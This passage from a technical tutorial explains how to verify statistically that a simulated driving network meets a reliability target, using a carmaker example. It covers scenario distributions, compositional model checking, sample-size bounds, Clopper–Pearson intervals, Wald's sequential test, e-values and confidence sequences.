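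A list of ranges may also allow physically impossible combinations, as ASAM's *6.3 Scenario abstraction* notes about its example of a logical scenario, which gives ranges for a car's starting speed, final speed and distance travelled. A tool must discard or adjust those combinations, and either choice changes the distribution again.

OpenSCENARIO XML has built-in distributions. ASAM's *9.3 Parameter value distribution file* describes an optional file that can assign weighted lists, histograms, and normal, log-normal, uniform or Poisson distributions, and can fix the random seed and the number of runs. However, each distribution covers one parameter, independently of the others. An engineer can specify how often it rains and how long the gaps are, but needs a custom extension to make gaps longer in rain. Neurohr and colleagues point out that the original definition of a logical scenario allowed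 relations between parameters, such as one car being slower than another, but the standard does not include them because practitioners had not adopted them.

### Fitting the distribution to driving records

Engineers often take the numbers for a scenario from recordings of real driving. Neurohr and colleagues describe how practitioners start from observed scenarios, replace the fixed values with ranges, and sometimes add probabilities. The carmaker would extract every recorded episode that starts with a car 5 to 80 m ahead in rated weather. It would then measure the speeds, gaps, weather and braking, and fit a curve or a histogram to them.

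In practice, scenarios combine measured distributions with ones chosen for convenience. In a study using Grand Theft Auto V, Fremont and colleagues based car colours on real statistics but drew car models uniformly from the game's 13. This matters little for sensors that don't detect colour, but the carmaker's network uses images and may have learned to estimate distance from the apparent size of familiar cars.

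Separate histograms for speed, gap and weather also don't record how the three are related. If impatient drivers follow closely at high speed in the rain, a program that draws the three independently will produce too few of these scenes. A smooth curve fitted to the data can make extreme values too rare, because the bulk of the data determines its shape.

Some events never appear in the records. If 10,000 independent episodes contain no overturned lorry, the true rate could still be as high as 4.6 in 10,000, at 99% confidence. Chang and colleagues criticise large collections of human driving data as incomplete, and add near-accidents that they reconstruct from collision reports using a large language model. A collision report doesn't record how often the situation occurs in ordinary driving, so these scenes can't be used in an estimate of p without a weight from another source.

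The frequency of even a common condition can be hard to estimate. Suppose the carmaker has 1,000 episodes from 20 days of recording, and 50 of them are rainy because it rained on one day. The estimated share is 5%, but the evidence about rain consists of 20 days, not 1,000 episodes. If the days are independent, an exact 95% interval for the share of rainy days runs from 0.1% to 25%. The network in the example fails once the share exceeds 16.7%, so the carmaker can't tell from these records whether it meets the contract. Simulating more runs would not help, because δ covers only random error in sampling from the chosen distribution, not error in choosing that distribution.

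### Reusing runs across scenarios

Because p is specific to one distribution, a team that changes the scenario normally has to simulate everything again. Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues (2026) proposed a way to reuse old runs in *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications*. They divide long drives into short primitive scenarios, simulate each separately, and combine the results. Their primitives are a straight road, an intersection, a roundabout and a curve. A composite scenario can put primitives in a fixed order, choose one at random, or shuffle several.

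Multiplying the pass rates of the parts would give the wrong answer if a requirement spans several of them. For example, one requirement in the study forbids a car from nearly stopping more than once. A car may nearly stop once on the straight and once at the intersection, passing both parts but failing the drive. Pomalapally and colleagues therefore translate the requirement into an automaton, whose state records what matters about the past. Here, the state records whether the car has nearly stopped zero times, once, or more than once.

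With invented numbers, suppose that after the straight, 70% of cars have had no near-stop, 25% have had one, and 5% have had too many. At the intersection, 60% of cars don't nearly stop, 30% do so once, and 10% more than once. The share of cars that break the rule by the end is

0.05 + 0.70 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.22,

so 78% satisfy it. Multiplying the separate pass rates, 95% and 90%, would have given 85.5%. Pomalapally and colleagues name a 2023 paper by Yalcinkaya and colleagues as the closest earlier work. It also combined results from separate scenarios, but only for requirements without memory, so it could not handle a rule that counts events across the drive.

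(The formula in the paper divides by the number of runs that make a given transition, which would make every transition that occurs at all certain. It should divide by all the runs that start from the same automaton state.)

The stored intersection runs may also start under the wrong conditions. For example, cars that have just driven down a straight may arrive faster than the cars in the stored runs. The method therefore weights each stored run by the density of its starting state among cars leaving the straight, divided by the density of that state among the stored runs. If a starting speed is three times as common among cars leaving the straight as among the stored runs, a run with that speed counts three times. The researchers estimate both densities by placing a small bell curve on every observed state and adding up the curves.

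These weights work only if the two groups overlap, because no weight can correct for a starting speed that never occurs in the stored runs. The density estimates become unreliable when the state has many dimensions. The method also assumes that the controller acts only on the current state. A network that tracks cars across frames carries memory from one part of the drive to the next, so it would break this assumption unless the state included that memory.

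For scenarios that choose one primitive at random, the method averages the results of the alternatives, weighted by their probabilities. For shuffled scenarios, it averages over the possible orders.

Pomalapally and colleagues built the method into VerifAI and tested a neural driving controller in the MetaDrive simulator. They paired each of seven composite scenarios with each of four requirements. For each of the 28 pairs, they compared the composed estimate, which used 1,000 runs of each primitive, with a baseline that simulated the whole drive 1,000 times.

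Some of the composed estimates agreed closely with the baseline. For a rule against driving slowly for more than three time steps in a row, on a five-part route, the baseline was 0.3820 and the composed estimate was 0.3819. The largest gap was 0.1162, between a baseline of 0.3100 and a composed estimate of 0.4262. The baseline's standard error there is about 0.015, so noise in the baseline can't explain it. The researchers attribute the gap to poor overlap between the end of one part and the start of the next.

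Across all 28 pairs, the average gap was about 0.04, four times the failure rate the carmaker's contract allows. For the two requirements that forbid unwanted behaviour, the composed estimate was higher than the baseline on nine of the ten fixed-order routes, which is also a concern because it made the controller look safer than the whole drives did.

The method's advantage is speed. In 15 minutes, it generated on average 14.6 times as many runs as the baseline, though its runs were shorter and each of the four primitives had its own 15 minutes. Its estimates were off by 0.029 on average, against 0.039 for the baseline. But the researchers measured each method against its own result from the 1,000-run experiment, so these errors show how quickly each method's estimates settle, not how accurate they are. The gain was greatest for shuffled routes, for which the baseline completed only 20 runs.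 When both methods had the same total computing time, their errors were nearly equal, at 0.038 and 0.039. The method still has the benefit that one set of stored runs can be reused for every composite scenario, while the baseline needs new runs for each.

Pomalapally and colleagues mention Hoeffding's inequality, a standard way to choose the number of runs for a given confidence, but they apply it only to the ordinary fraction of passing runs. They derive no confidence bound for the weighted estimates, whose errors also come from the estimated densities and from poor overlap. The carmaker could use the method to quickly find road layouts that look troublesome, but it would still have to simulate whole runs from its declared distribution to claim p ≥ 0.99.

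## How many runs: fixed sample sizes

The carmaker still has to choose the number of runs, n. The simplest plans fix n before the campaign and judge the result once, after the last run. The right n depends on the question and the statistical method. Estimating p to within a small margin can take tens of thousands of runs, while showing that p is at least 0.99 can take only 459. A poor choice of method can multiply the number of runs by 40. At the 4.5 minutes per scenario that Goyal and colleagues needed in CARLA, 459 runs take about 34 hours on one machine, and 28,400 runs take about three months.

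### The Chernoff–Hoeffding bound

Several statistical model checkers choose n with one formula:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

In the formula, ln is the natural logarithm, ε is the half-width and δ is the error probability. If n satisfies the formula, the fraction of passing runs lies within ε of p with probability at least 1−δ, whatever p is. *Some inequalities relating to the partial sum of binomial probabilities* (Okamoto, 1959) proved the underlying bound for proportions, and Hoeffding extended it in 1963 to averages of any bounded quantities. *Formal Verification of Probabilistic SystemC Models with Statistical Model Checking* (Ngo and Legay, 2016) gives the same formula for simulations of hardware designs.

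The derivation starts with the chance that a campaign looks too good. Let S be the number of passing runs, and let f be a fraction larger than p. For any positive number t, S reaches fn exactly when e^(tS) reaches e^(tfn). Markov's inequality limits the chance that a non-negative random quantity reaches some level to its mean divided by that level. Therefore

P(S ≥ fn) ≤ mean of e^(tS) / e^(tfn).

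Each run multiplies e^(tS) by e^t if it passes, which has probability p, and by 1 if it fails. Because the runs are independent, the mean of the product is the product of the means:

P(S ≥ fn) ≤ [ (1 − p + p·e^t) / e^(tf) ]^n.

This inequality holds for every positive t, so the best bound comes from the t that makes the right side smallest. As Mulzer (2018), in *Five Proofs of Chernoff's Bound with Applications*, shows, that t satisfies e^t = f(1−p) / (p(1−f)), and substituting it gives

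P(S ≥ fn) ≤ e^(−n·D(f, p)), where D(f, p) = f·ln(f/p) + (1−f)·ln((1−f)/(1−p)).

This is Chernoff's bound, where D is the relative entropy. It measures how easily a series of tosses can distinguish a coin with bias f from one with bias p. It is zero when f equals p and grows as they move apart.

A simpler expression can replace D. Viewed as a function of f, D has value zero and slope zero at f = p, and its second derivative is 1/(f(1−f)). The product f(1−f) never exceeds 1/4, so the second derivative is never below 4. D is therefore at least 2(f−p)². Setting f = p + ε gives

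P(S ≥ (p + ε)n) ≤ e^(−2nε²).

Counting violations instead of passes gives the same limit on the chance that the campaign's pass rate is too low by ε or more. The two chances add up to at most 2e^(−2nε²). Requiring this sum to be at most δ and solving for n gives the formula. The 2 inside the logarithm accounts for the two directions of error.

With δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the formula requires 18,445 runs. Lowering δ to 0.01 raises this to 26,492. Halving ε as well quadruples it to 105,967, because the number of runs is proportional to 1/ε² but grows only logarithmically as δ shrinks.

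The names of these bounds vary between sources. Gerbessiotis (2025), in *A survey of Chernoff and Hoeffding bounds*, explains that Hoeffding's strongest theorem becomes the relative-entropy bound when each run either passes or fails, so "Chernoff bound" and "Hoeffding bound" can refer to the same inequality. An engineer who reads that a tool uses "the Chernoff bound" should check which formula it uses, because different formulas can require very different numbers of runs.

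### Why the simple formula is wasteful near p = 1

Suppose the engineers expect 99.9% of runs to pass and want to conclude that p is at least 0.99. They need protection only against a campaign that looks too good, so ln(1/δ) replaces ln(2/δ). The observed fraction exceeds the threshold by 0.009, and the simple formula requires

n ≥ ln(100) / (2 × 0.009²) = 28,427 runs.

The relative-entropy form uses D(0.999, 0.99) = 0.00674 instead of 2 × 0.009² = 0.000162:

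n ≥ ln(100) / 0.00674 = 684 runs.

Both calculations bound the same event at the same confidence, but the first needs about 42 times as many runs because it replaces the second derivative of D with 4, its value at f = 0.5. The second derivative is 101 at f = 0.99 and 1,001 at f = 0.999.

This is because results scatter much less when nearly every run passes. Over many campaigns of 1,000 runs, the observed fraction has a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points if p is 0.5, but 0.3 points if p is 0.99. The simple formula allows for the larger scatter because it has to hold for every p.

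Inequalities by Bennett and Bernstein use the variance of a single run, but this variance is p(1−p), which is unknown because p is. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) prove in *What Are the Odds?* that with a variance of 1/4, the only value that is safe for every p, Bennett's inequality is always worse than Hoeffding's.

The figure of 684 is slightly artificial, because 99.9% of 684 runs is not a whole number. With exactly one violation, the relative-entropy bound requires 761 runs. Since the number of passing runs follows the binomial distribution, a computer can also calculate the chance directly instead of using the bound, which lowers the requirement to 662 runs.

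### The exact Clopper–Pearson interval

Clopper and Pearson published the direct calculation in 1934. Their interval contains every value of p that the observed count does not contradict too strongly. If k of n runs pass, the lower limit L is the value of p at which k or more passes would have probability δ/2. The upper limit U is the value at which k or fewer passes would have probability δ/2. If no run passes, L is 0, and if every run passes, U is 1. In all other cases,

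L = B(δ/2; k, n−k+1) and U = B(1−δ/2; k+1, n−k),

where B(x; a, b) is the x-quantile of the beta distribution with parameters a and b, a function in most statistics libraries.

The carmaker needs only the lower limit, so it can use all of δ there instead of half. For 1,000 runs at 99% confidence, the lower limit is 0.9916 with two violations and 0.9884 with four. With three, it is 0.98999, just below the required 0.99, but one more passing run would be enough.

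*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), which applies this limit to the reliability of AI agents, gives a short proof that it is sound. The limit is wrong when L is above the true p. Let x be the smallest count for which the probability of x or more passes, at the true p, is below δ. By the definition of L, the limit is wrong exactly when the number of passes reaches x, so it is wrong with probability below δ. The proof uses no approximation, so it holds for every n and every p.

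This method's real error rate is usually below δ, although statisticians often call the method "exact". The number of passing runs is a whole number, so the error rate moves in steps and can rarely equal δ. The method is therefore somewhat cautious, but much less so than the simple formula, the Okamoto bound. Budde and colleagues report that for δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the Okamoto bound needs 18,445 runs, while Clopper–Pearson needs at most 9,701.

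The width of a Clopper–Pearson interval depends on how many runs pass. Meggendorfer and colleagues prove that the interval is widest when exactly half do. An engineer can therefore choose n in advance by finding the smallest n that gives a narrow enough interval even in that case. If 99% of the 9,701 runs pass, the half-width is about 0.002, a fifth of the maximum the engineer asked for.

A two-step plan can avoid some of this excess. The engineers use part of δ for a first batch of runs, which gives a rough interval for p. They then use the rest of δ to calculate n from the value in that interval closest to 1/2. Budde and colleagues describe this procedure as sound and say it needs fewer runs than planning for p = 1/2.

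### Campaigns with no violations

If the carmaker only wants to show that p is at least θ, the cheapest plan requires every run to pass. Suppose the true p is below θ. The chance that n independent runs all pass is p^n, which is less than θ^n. To keep the chance of a wrong verdict at or below δ, the carmaker needs θ^n ≤ δ. Taking logarithms and dividing by ln θ, which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

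n ≥ ln δ / ln θ.

For θ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the result is 458.2, so the carmaker needs 459 runs. With 458, a network whose p is just below 0.99 could pass with a probability of 1.002%.

The rule is the Clopper–Pearson lower limit for a campaign without violations, with all of δ assigned to that limit. An ordinary two-sided interval assigns only δ/2 to its lower end, so an engineer who uses that end needs 528 runs to reach the same conclusion.

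Each further nine in the required probability multiplies the cost by about ten:

| Required probability θ | Violation-free runs at 99% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 4,603 |
| 0.9999 | 46,050 |

At 4.5 minutes per run, the last campaign would take one machine 144 days. Even smaller failure probabilities call for special sampling methods. Raising the confidence level adds far fewer runs than lowering the failure probability. For θ = 0.99, going from 99% to 99.9% confidence takes 688 runs instead of 459.

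A simpler version of the rule is n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (1−θ), which always gives enough runs because −ln θ is larger than 1−θ. *Energy-preserving Bayesian model reduction* (2026) uses it to certify that simplified physical models remain stable, with about 3,000 samples for a probability of 0.999 at 95% confidence. For the carmaker, it gives 461 runs, two more than necessary. The number 459 also appears in bounds on quantiles, which apply when engineers record the size of each run's error instead of a verdict.

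### The chance that a good network passes

The 459-run plan protects the public well, but it can leave the carmaker with a high risk of rejecting an adequate network. Suppose the true p is 0.995, so the network violates its contract half as often as the requirement allows. The chance that all 459 runs pass is 0.995^459, or 10%, so the carmaker would reject the network nine times out of ten.

The power of a test is the probability that a good component passes it. To pass the 459-run plan 90% of the time, the network would need a p of about 0.99977. That is one violation in about 4,400 runs, although the requirement allows one in 100.

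A plan that tolerates some violations has more power, but needs more runs to keep δ at 0.01. If it tolerates one, a network at the threshold can pass either with no violations or with exactly one. The carmaker therefore needs

0.99^n + n × 0.01 × 0.99^(n−1) ≤ 0.01,

and the smallest n that satisfies this is 662. Plans that tolerate more violations follow in the same way, by adding further terms of the binomial distribution.

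| Violations allowed | Runs | Chance of passing if p = 0.995 | Chance of passing if p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 459 | 10% | 63% |
| 1 | 662 | 16% | 86% |
| 2 | 838 | 21% | 95% |
| 3 | 1,001 | 26% | 98% |
| 25 | 3,924 | 90% | over 99.9% |

All five plans pass a network at most 1% of the time if p is 0.99 or lower, but they differ in how often they pass better networks. For a network with p = 0.999, going from 459 to 838 runs raises the chance of passing from 63% to 95%. For a network with p = 0.995, the smallest plan that passes it at least 90% of the time needs 3,924 runs, because 0.995 is much harder to tell from 0.99 than 0.999 is.

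A safety standard may limit only the chance of accepting a bad network, but the carmaker should also choose a limit on the chance of rejecting a good one before it pays for the runs. A few hundred pilot runs can give a rough estimate of p. If the estimate is about 0.999, the plan that allows two violations is a sensible choice. If it is about 0.995, improving the network may cost less than proving that it is just good enough.

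The carmaker has to choose one plan and keep to it. Suppose it starts with 459 runs, sees one violation, adds 203 runs without another, and claims to have passed the 662-run plan. A network with p = 0.99 can now pass in two ways. It can complete the first 459 runs without a violation, with probability 0.99%, or have one violation in those runs and none in the next 203, which adds 0.60%. The total is 1.6%, above the permitted 1%. Sequential tests let engineers look at the results early, but adjust the criteria to account for it.

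### Why the normal approximation fails

Many textbooks teach the Wald interval, which treats the observed fraction as if it followed a bell curve. Its lower limit is

f − z·√(f(1−f)/n),

where f is the observed fraction and z is 2.326 for a one-sided limit at 99% confidence. The formula is easy to compute, and for values of p near 1/2 and a large n it is often accurate enough.

The normal approximation has two problems near p = 1. It uses a symmetric bell curve, but the distribution of the number of violations is skewed, because the number can rise far above its mean but can't fall below zero. It also estimates the scatter from the same runs as p, so a campaign that happens to have unusually few violations gives an estimate of p that is too high and a margin that is too small. Both errors make the network look more reliable than it is.

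The carmaker's first example, with 996 passes in 1,000 runs, shows the effect. The Wald lower limit is 0.9914, so the network appears to meet the 0.99 requirement, but the Clopper–Pearson limit is 0.9884, which is too low. If p is exactly 0.99, 2.9% of campaigns have four or fewer violations, and the Wald limit is above 0.99 in all of them. The Wald method's error rate is therefore almost three times the 1% maximum it is supposed to guarantee.

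Under a common classroom rule, the approximation is acceptable if the expected numbers of successes and failures are both at least five. This campaign satisfies the rule, with ten expected violations. Brown, Cai and DasGupta concluded in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (2001) that such rules are defective and that the interval behaves erratically far more often than statisticians realise.

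Budde and colleagues evaluated several methods without simulation. For a given n and p, they computed the binomial probability of each possible number of passing runs, then added up the probabilities of the counts whose intervals contained p. This sum is the coverage, which should never fall below the stated confidence.

The comparison used 50 runs and 90% confidence. The Wald interval's coverage fell below 90% for many values of p. At p = 0.99, the same calculation gives a coverage of only 39%, mainly because the interval has zero width whenever all 50 runs pass. The Okamoto bound's coverage stayed above 98% throughout, so it uses more runs than 90% confidence requires. Clopper–Pearson coverage also stayed above 90%, but by a smaller margin.

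Some better-known alternatives to the Wald interval, such as the Wilson interval, reach the stated confidence only on average over all values of p, but the carmaker needs it for the particular p of its network. Meggendorfer and colleagues originally listed a corrected version of the Wilson interval as sound. Budde and colleagues, a group that includes the same three researchers, now class it as unsound because its coverage can fall slightly short at high confidence when p is near 0 or 1, where safety requirements lie.

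The group also ran simulations for averages of numerical quantities, such as the number of messages a protocol sends. They took 44 test cases from a public collection of models, drew 1,000 runs for each, computed a 95% interval from the normal approximation, and repeated this 5,000 times. In 10 of the 44 cases, the intervals contained the true average less than 95% of the time, by more than chance could explain. The lowest rate was 90.8%. In a separate example, where a rare event with a high value dominated the average, the interval contained the true average only 39% of the time. These results matter to an engineer reporting a network's mean distance error, but they don't measure errors in pass-or-fail campaigns.

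### What the tools use by default

Budde and colleagues surveyed the default methods of the statistical model checkers they knew of, using publications, documentation and, for some tools, the software itself. Of the eight tools that accept a fixed number of runs for estimating a probability, five use a sound method.

| Default method for a fixed n | Sound | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson | yes | COSMOS, UPPAAL SMC |
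| Okamoto bound | yes, but wasteful | C-SMC, Plasma Lab, older versions of MODES |
| Wilson, uncorrected | no | FIG |
| Student's t | no | PRISM |
| Normal approximation | no | SBIP |

The results are worse when the user specifies ε and lets the tool choose n. In that case, only two of ten tools, Plasma Lab and SBIP, use a method proven sound, and both rely on the Okamoto bound. Most of the others check the interval after every run and stop as soon as it is narrow enough, which is unsound even if the interval method is sound for a fixed n. The group changed its own tool, MODES, to calculate n in advance from the Clopper–Pearson worst case.

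A tool's documentation may also prove a bound for a different method from the one its software uses. *AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents, proves its error bound for the Clopper–Pearson interval but uses the Wilson interval in practice, on the grounds that their coverage is similar. With the carmaker's numbers and no violations, the substitution is safe because the two-sided Wilson interval needs more runs for its lower limit to reach 0.99 (657, against 528 for Clopper–Pearson). At 90% confidence the Wilson interval needs fewer runs than Clopper–Pearson, so a network can be accepted after fewer runs than the proof supports.

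The carmaker's engineers can compute the Clopper–Pearson limits themselves instead of relying on a tool's default. They need only n and the number of passing runs, which they can get from any simulator. They can also test a tool with the earlier example of 100 passes in 100 runs. At 99% confidence, the two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval starts at 0.948, while the Wald interval starts at 1.

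## Stopping early: sequential tests

A fixed plan can require simulations long after the verdict is settled. The plan with 3,924 runs allows 25 violations, and a network that fails one run in ten will have its 26th after about 260 runs. The engineers can stop there, because the remaining runs can't change the verdict. Stopping early to accept a network is harder, since a good record after a few hundred runs may be luck. A sequential test checks the evidence after every run, and its stopping boundaries account for the repeated checking.

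### Wald's test, line by line

The best-known sequential test comes from Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. It is called the sequential probability ratio test, or SPRT, and compares two values of p at the edges of the indifference region. With a region from 0.985 to 0.995, a good network has p = 0.995 and a bad one has p = 0.985. The carmaker allows a 1% chance of accepting the bad network (δ) and a 1% chance of rejecting the good one (β). The whole test is:

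```
score = 0
repeat:
    simulate one new run
    if it passes: score = score + 0.0101    # ln(0.995/0.985)
    if it fails:  score = score - 1.0986    # ln(0.005/0.015)
    if score >= 4.595:  accept and stop     # ln 99
    if score <= -4.595: reject and stop     # -ln 99
```

The score is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results so far if p = 0.995, divided by their probability if p = 0.985. A pass is slightly more likely if p = 0.995, so it raises the score a little. A violation is three times as likely if p = 0.985, so it lowers the score by ln 3.

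The two error rates set the boundaries. The test accepts when the ratio reaches (1−β)/δ, which is 99 here, and rejects when it falls to β/(1−δ), or 1/99. Every sequence of results that ends in acceptance is therefore at least 99 times as likely for the good network as for the bad one. Adding up the probabilities of these sequences shows that the bad network's chance of acceptance is at most 1/99 of the good network's, and so at most 1.01%. An engineer who needs a strict 1% limit can raise the upper boundary from 99 to 100, which adds one run to a campaign without violations.

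Wald's boundaries can slightly exceed one of the stated error rates, but they are usually cautious in practice. Legay and Delahaye give an example with target error rates of 20% and 10%. The boundaries guarantee only 22.2% and 12.5%, but 10,000 simulated repetitions gave 17.5% and 8.2%. (Their printed stopping rule swaps the two verdicts, so code copied from it would accept the bad networks.)

If no run fails, the carmaker's test accepts after 455 runs (4.595/0.0101). Each violation raises the number of passes required by about 109 (1.0986/0.0101 is 108.8), so with one violation it accepts after 564 passes.

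The average length of a campaign depends on the true p. At p = 0.995, the score rises by

0.995 × 0.0101 − 0.005 × 1.0986 = 0.00456

per run on average, so it takes about 990 runs to reach a boundary. At p = 0.985, it takes about 690. The worst case is p ≈ 0.991, where passes and violations balance and the score has no trend. It then reaches a boundary only through random fluctuation, which takes about 1,900 runs on average. These figures use Wald's approximation, which ignores how far the last step carries the score past a boundary.

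Engineers can run the simulations in parallel, but they must add the results to the score in the order they started the runs. If scenes with rain and dense traffic take longer to render, adding results as runs finish would include too many easy scenes at first, and the score could cross the upper boundary too soon.

### No guarantee inside the indifference region

Zuliani notes that the test can also decide between p ≤ 0.985 and p ≥ 0.995, with the same error bounds as for the single values p = 0.985 and p = 0.995. (If those two values have equal prior probabilities, the test is also the same as a Bayes factor test.) When p is between 0.985 and 0.995, there is no guarantee about the verdict. A network with p = 0.99 passes almost a third of the time, and one with p = 0.991 about half the time.

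Budde and colleagues count the SPRT as sound if the user accepts wrong verdicts inside the indifference region. The carmaker therefore needs a region that starts at 0.99. With a region from 0.99 to 0.995, a 1% chance of accepting a bad network and a 10% chance of rejecting a good one, the SPRT needs an average of about 2,470 runs if p is 0.995 and 1,140 if p is 0.99. A fixed plan with the same error rates always needs 3,924 runs to accept a network.

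Narrowing the region increases the number of runs, which according to Zuliani is inversely proportional to the square of the region's width. Halving the original region's width, to 0.9875–0.9925, raises the average for a network at the upper edge from 990 runs to about 3,800.

### In what sense the test is optimal

*Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (Wald and Wolfowitz, 1948) proves that, at either of the two hypothesised values, the sequential probability ratio test needs no more runs on average than any other sequential or fixed-size test with the same or smaller error rates. The result applies only at those two values and only to the average number of runs.

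Between the two values, the SPRT can need more runs on average than a fixed-size test. *A computational approach to the Kiefer-Weiss problem* (Novikov, Novikov and Farkhshatov, 2021) gives exact figures for distinguishing a success rate of 5% from one of 15%. With both error rates at 1%, the fixed-size test takes 181 observations. At a true rate of about 8.7%, the SPRT takes 173 on average, but one campaign in a hundred needs about 660 or more. With error rates of 0.1%, the SPRT takes 388 on average and the fixed-size test takes 322.

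An alternative is the Kiefer–Weiss test, which minimises the largest average number of observations over all values of p. In the first of these cases, it averages 134 at the same intermediate rate and never takes more than 302. Novikov and colleagues add that the average at this rate has limited practical importance, because the verdict there is about as useful as a coin toss. The carmaker has to book computing time, so the long campaigns are a bigger problem for it than the average.

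The simplest remedy is to cap the number of runs. If the test reaches the cap without a verdict, the carmaker rejects the network. The cap can't increase the chance of accepting a bad network, but it increases the chance of rejecting a good one.

### Why engineers can't stop when an interval looks good

Recomputing an ordinary confidence interval after every run and stopping once it is narrow enough can reduce its coverage below the stated confidence. The Chow–Robbins procedure, for example, stops when the half-width of the Wald interval is at most ε. Chow and Robbins showed that its coverage approaches the stated confidence as ε shrinks to zero, but the coverage can be too low for any ε that an engineer might use. In an extreme case, the first run passes and the procedure stops at once, because the Wald interval then has zero width. Requiring a minimum number of runs prevents this but still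 doesn't guarantee the stated coverage.

Replacing the Wald interval with the Clopper–Pearson interval doesn't solve the problem either. Budde and colleagues calculated the coverage of both procedures for 90% confidence and ε = 0.05, and both fell below 90% for some values of p. Coverage falls short because the interval's width and the estimate come from the same runs. Near p = 1, the interval narrows sooner when few violations occur by chance, so the procedure tends to stop when the estimate is too high.

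The error rate also rises if the carmaker recomputes the one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit after every run and stops when it exceeds 0.99. Moving from the 459-run plan to the 662-run plan after a violation raises the error rate to 1.6%, and recomputing after every run makes every larger plan available as well. If p is exactly 0.99, the chance that the network has passed is 2.0% after 838 runs and 2.4% after 1,001, and it keeps rising with more runs.

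Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, prove that for some values of p, standard intervals, including Clopper–Pearson, are certain to exclude p at some point if δ is small enough and the campaign has no limit.

One fix is to use a stricter confidence level at each check, so that the overall error rate stays below δ. Budde and colleagues describe a method by Frey that calculates this level in advance, but the calculation becomes very hard somewhere between 100 and 1,000 runs. If the carmaker needs only four checks at planned points, it can allow an error probability of δ/4 at each. The first check then requires 597 runs without a violation, compared with 459 for a single check.

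### E-values

An e-value is a measure of evidence that stays valid however often the engineers look at it. In *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs*, Brannath and Fischer (2026) define it as a quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. The carmaker's null hypothesis is that the network is not good enough, meaning p ≤ 0.99.

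It helps to think of a bet against this hypothesis. The stake starts at 1 euro. To set the odds, the carmaker chooses an alternative value that it thinks p might have, such as 0.999. Each pass multiplies the stake by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.0091, and each violation multiplies it by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1. If p is exactly 0.99, the average multiplier is

0.99 × (0.999/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.999 + 0.001 = 1,

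so the bet is fair. If p is lower, the bet loses money on average.

Under the null hypothesis, the bets are fair or losing, and no stopping rule can make them profitable on average. The average stake when the engineers stop is therefore at most 1 euro. If they stop as soon as the stake reaches 100 euros, this can happen at most 1% of the time, because otherwise the average would exceed 1 euro. This is a case of Ville's inequality, which says that the chance of the stake ever reaching 1/δ is at most δ. The carmaker can therefore check after every run and accept the network as soon as the stake reaches 100 euros.

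Without a violation, this takes 509 runs. With one violation, it takes 764 passes, because a tenfold loss costs about 254 passes.

| Violations | Runs in a fixed plan | Runs with the e-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 459 | 509 |
| 1 | 662 | 765 |
| 2 | 838 | 1,020 |

The fixed plans need fewer runs in each row, but the carmaker has to choose a row before testing starts. With the e-value, the carmaker can accept the network after 509 runs if there are no violations, and otherwise continue to 765 or 1,020 runs.

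As Brannath and Fischer point out, a test built from likelihood ratios in this way is Wald's test without the lower boundary. It can accept a network but never rejects one, so the carmaker still needs a limit on its budget. In return, the carmaker can interrupt the campaign and continue later. After 400 clean runs the stake is 37 euros, which isn't enough to accept the network, but next month's runs can start from that stake. This works only if the network stays the same, since a retrained network is a new product with its own p.

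### Choosing the bet

The alternative value affects how long the test takes, but not its error rate. With an alternative of 1, each pass multiplies the stake by 1/0.99 and a single violation reduces it to zero, which makes the test identical to the fixed plan with 459 clean runs. With a lower alternative, the stake grows more slowly but shrinks less after a violation.

*Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) uses a more cautious bet in an example with a robot. The goal is to show, at 95% confidence, that less than 10% of the time the robot ends up closer to an obstacle than predicted. Each step without such an error multiplies the stake by 1.05, and each error multiplies it by 0.55. After 62 steps without an error, the stake exceeds 20 (1/0.05), the threshold for 95% confidence. The most aggressive bet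 would need only 29 such steps, but a single error would reduce the stake to zero. The test doesn't require independent steps, which matters for a moving robot because each step starts where the last one ended.

A badly chosen alternative can prevent a good network from passing. If the carmaker bets on 0.999 but p is actually 0.995, the stake tends to shrink even though the network meets the requirement. With this bet, the stake tends to grow only if p is above about 0.996.

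Trakas and colleagues reduce this risk by placing several bets at once and averaging the stakes, which gives another valid e-value. If the carmaker split its euro equally between alternatives of 0.995, 0.999 and 0.9999, it would need 520 clean runs instead of 509. When p is 0.995, Trakas and colleagues' bound on the average duration is about 3,700 runs, so a network that would probably never pass with the single bet eventually passes with the split bet.

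### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence gives an interval for p after every run. With probability at least 1−δ, all of these intervals contain p, however long the campaign lasts. An ordinary confidence interval is guaranteed to contain p with that probability only if the number of runs, n, is chosen in advance.

Kueffner and colleagues build such sequences by betting against every possible value of p at once. They discard a value if the stake in its bet ever reaches 1/δ, and the remaining values form the interval. Each bet uses a prediction based on the earlier runs instead of a fixed alternative, so nobody has to guess p in advance. The prediction for a run must not depend on that run's result, or the bet would no longer be fair.

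Leaving the alternative open requires more runs. One of their confidence sequences starts by treating all values of p as equally plausible. With no violations, its lower limit exceeds 0.99 after 1,161 runs at 99% confidence, more than twice as many as the bet on 0.999 needs. That is a lot of runs for a yes-or-no verdict, but the sequence also produces an estimate at any time and for any threshold.

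### Sampling Markov decision processes

Kueffner and colleagues developed their method for Markov decision processes, models in which a controller chooses an action in each state and chance determines the next state. The method estimates the highest probability of reaching a target under any strategy when the transition probabilities are unknown.

The usual method simulates a batch of paths, computes an interval for each transition probability, and derives bounds on the answer. If these bounds are too far apart, it simulates another batch and repeats the calculation. Most earlier papers used the full confidence level in every round, which is the stopping error described above. According to Kueffner and colleagues, this invalidates those papers' correctness proofs.

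The new method divides δ among all state-action pairs and maintains a confidence sequence for each. It can then update its bounds after every sample and direct the next simulations towards the actions that look best. A variant called ValueTest bounds the value of each action directly rather than through individual transition probabilities.

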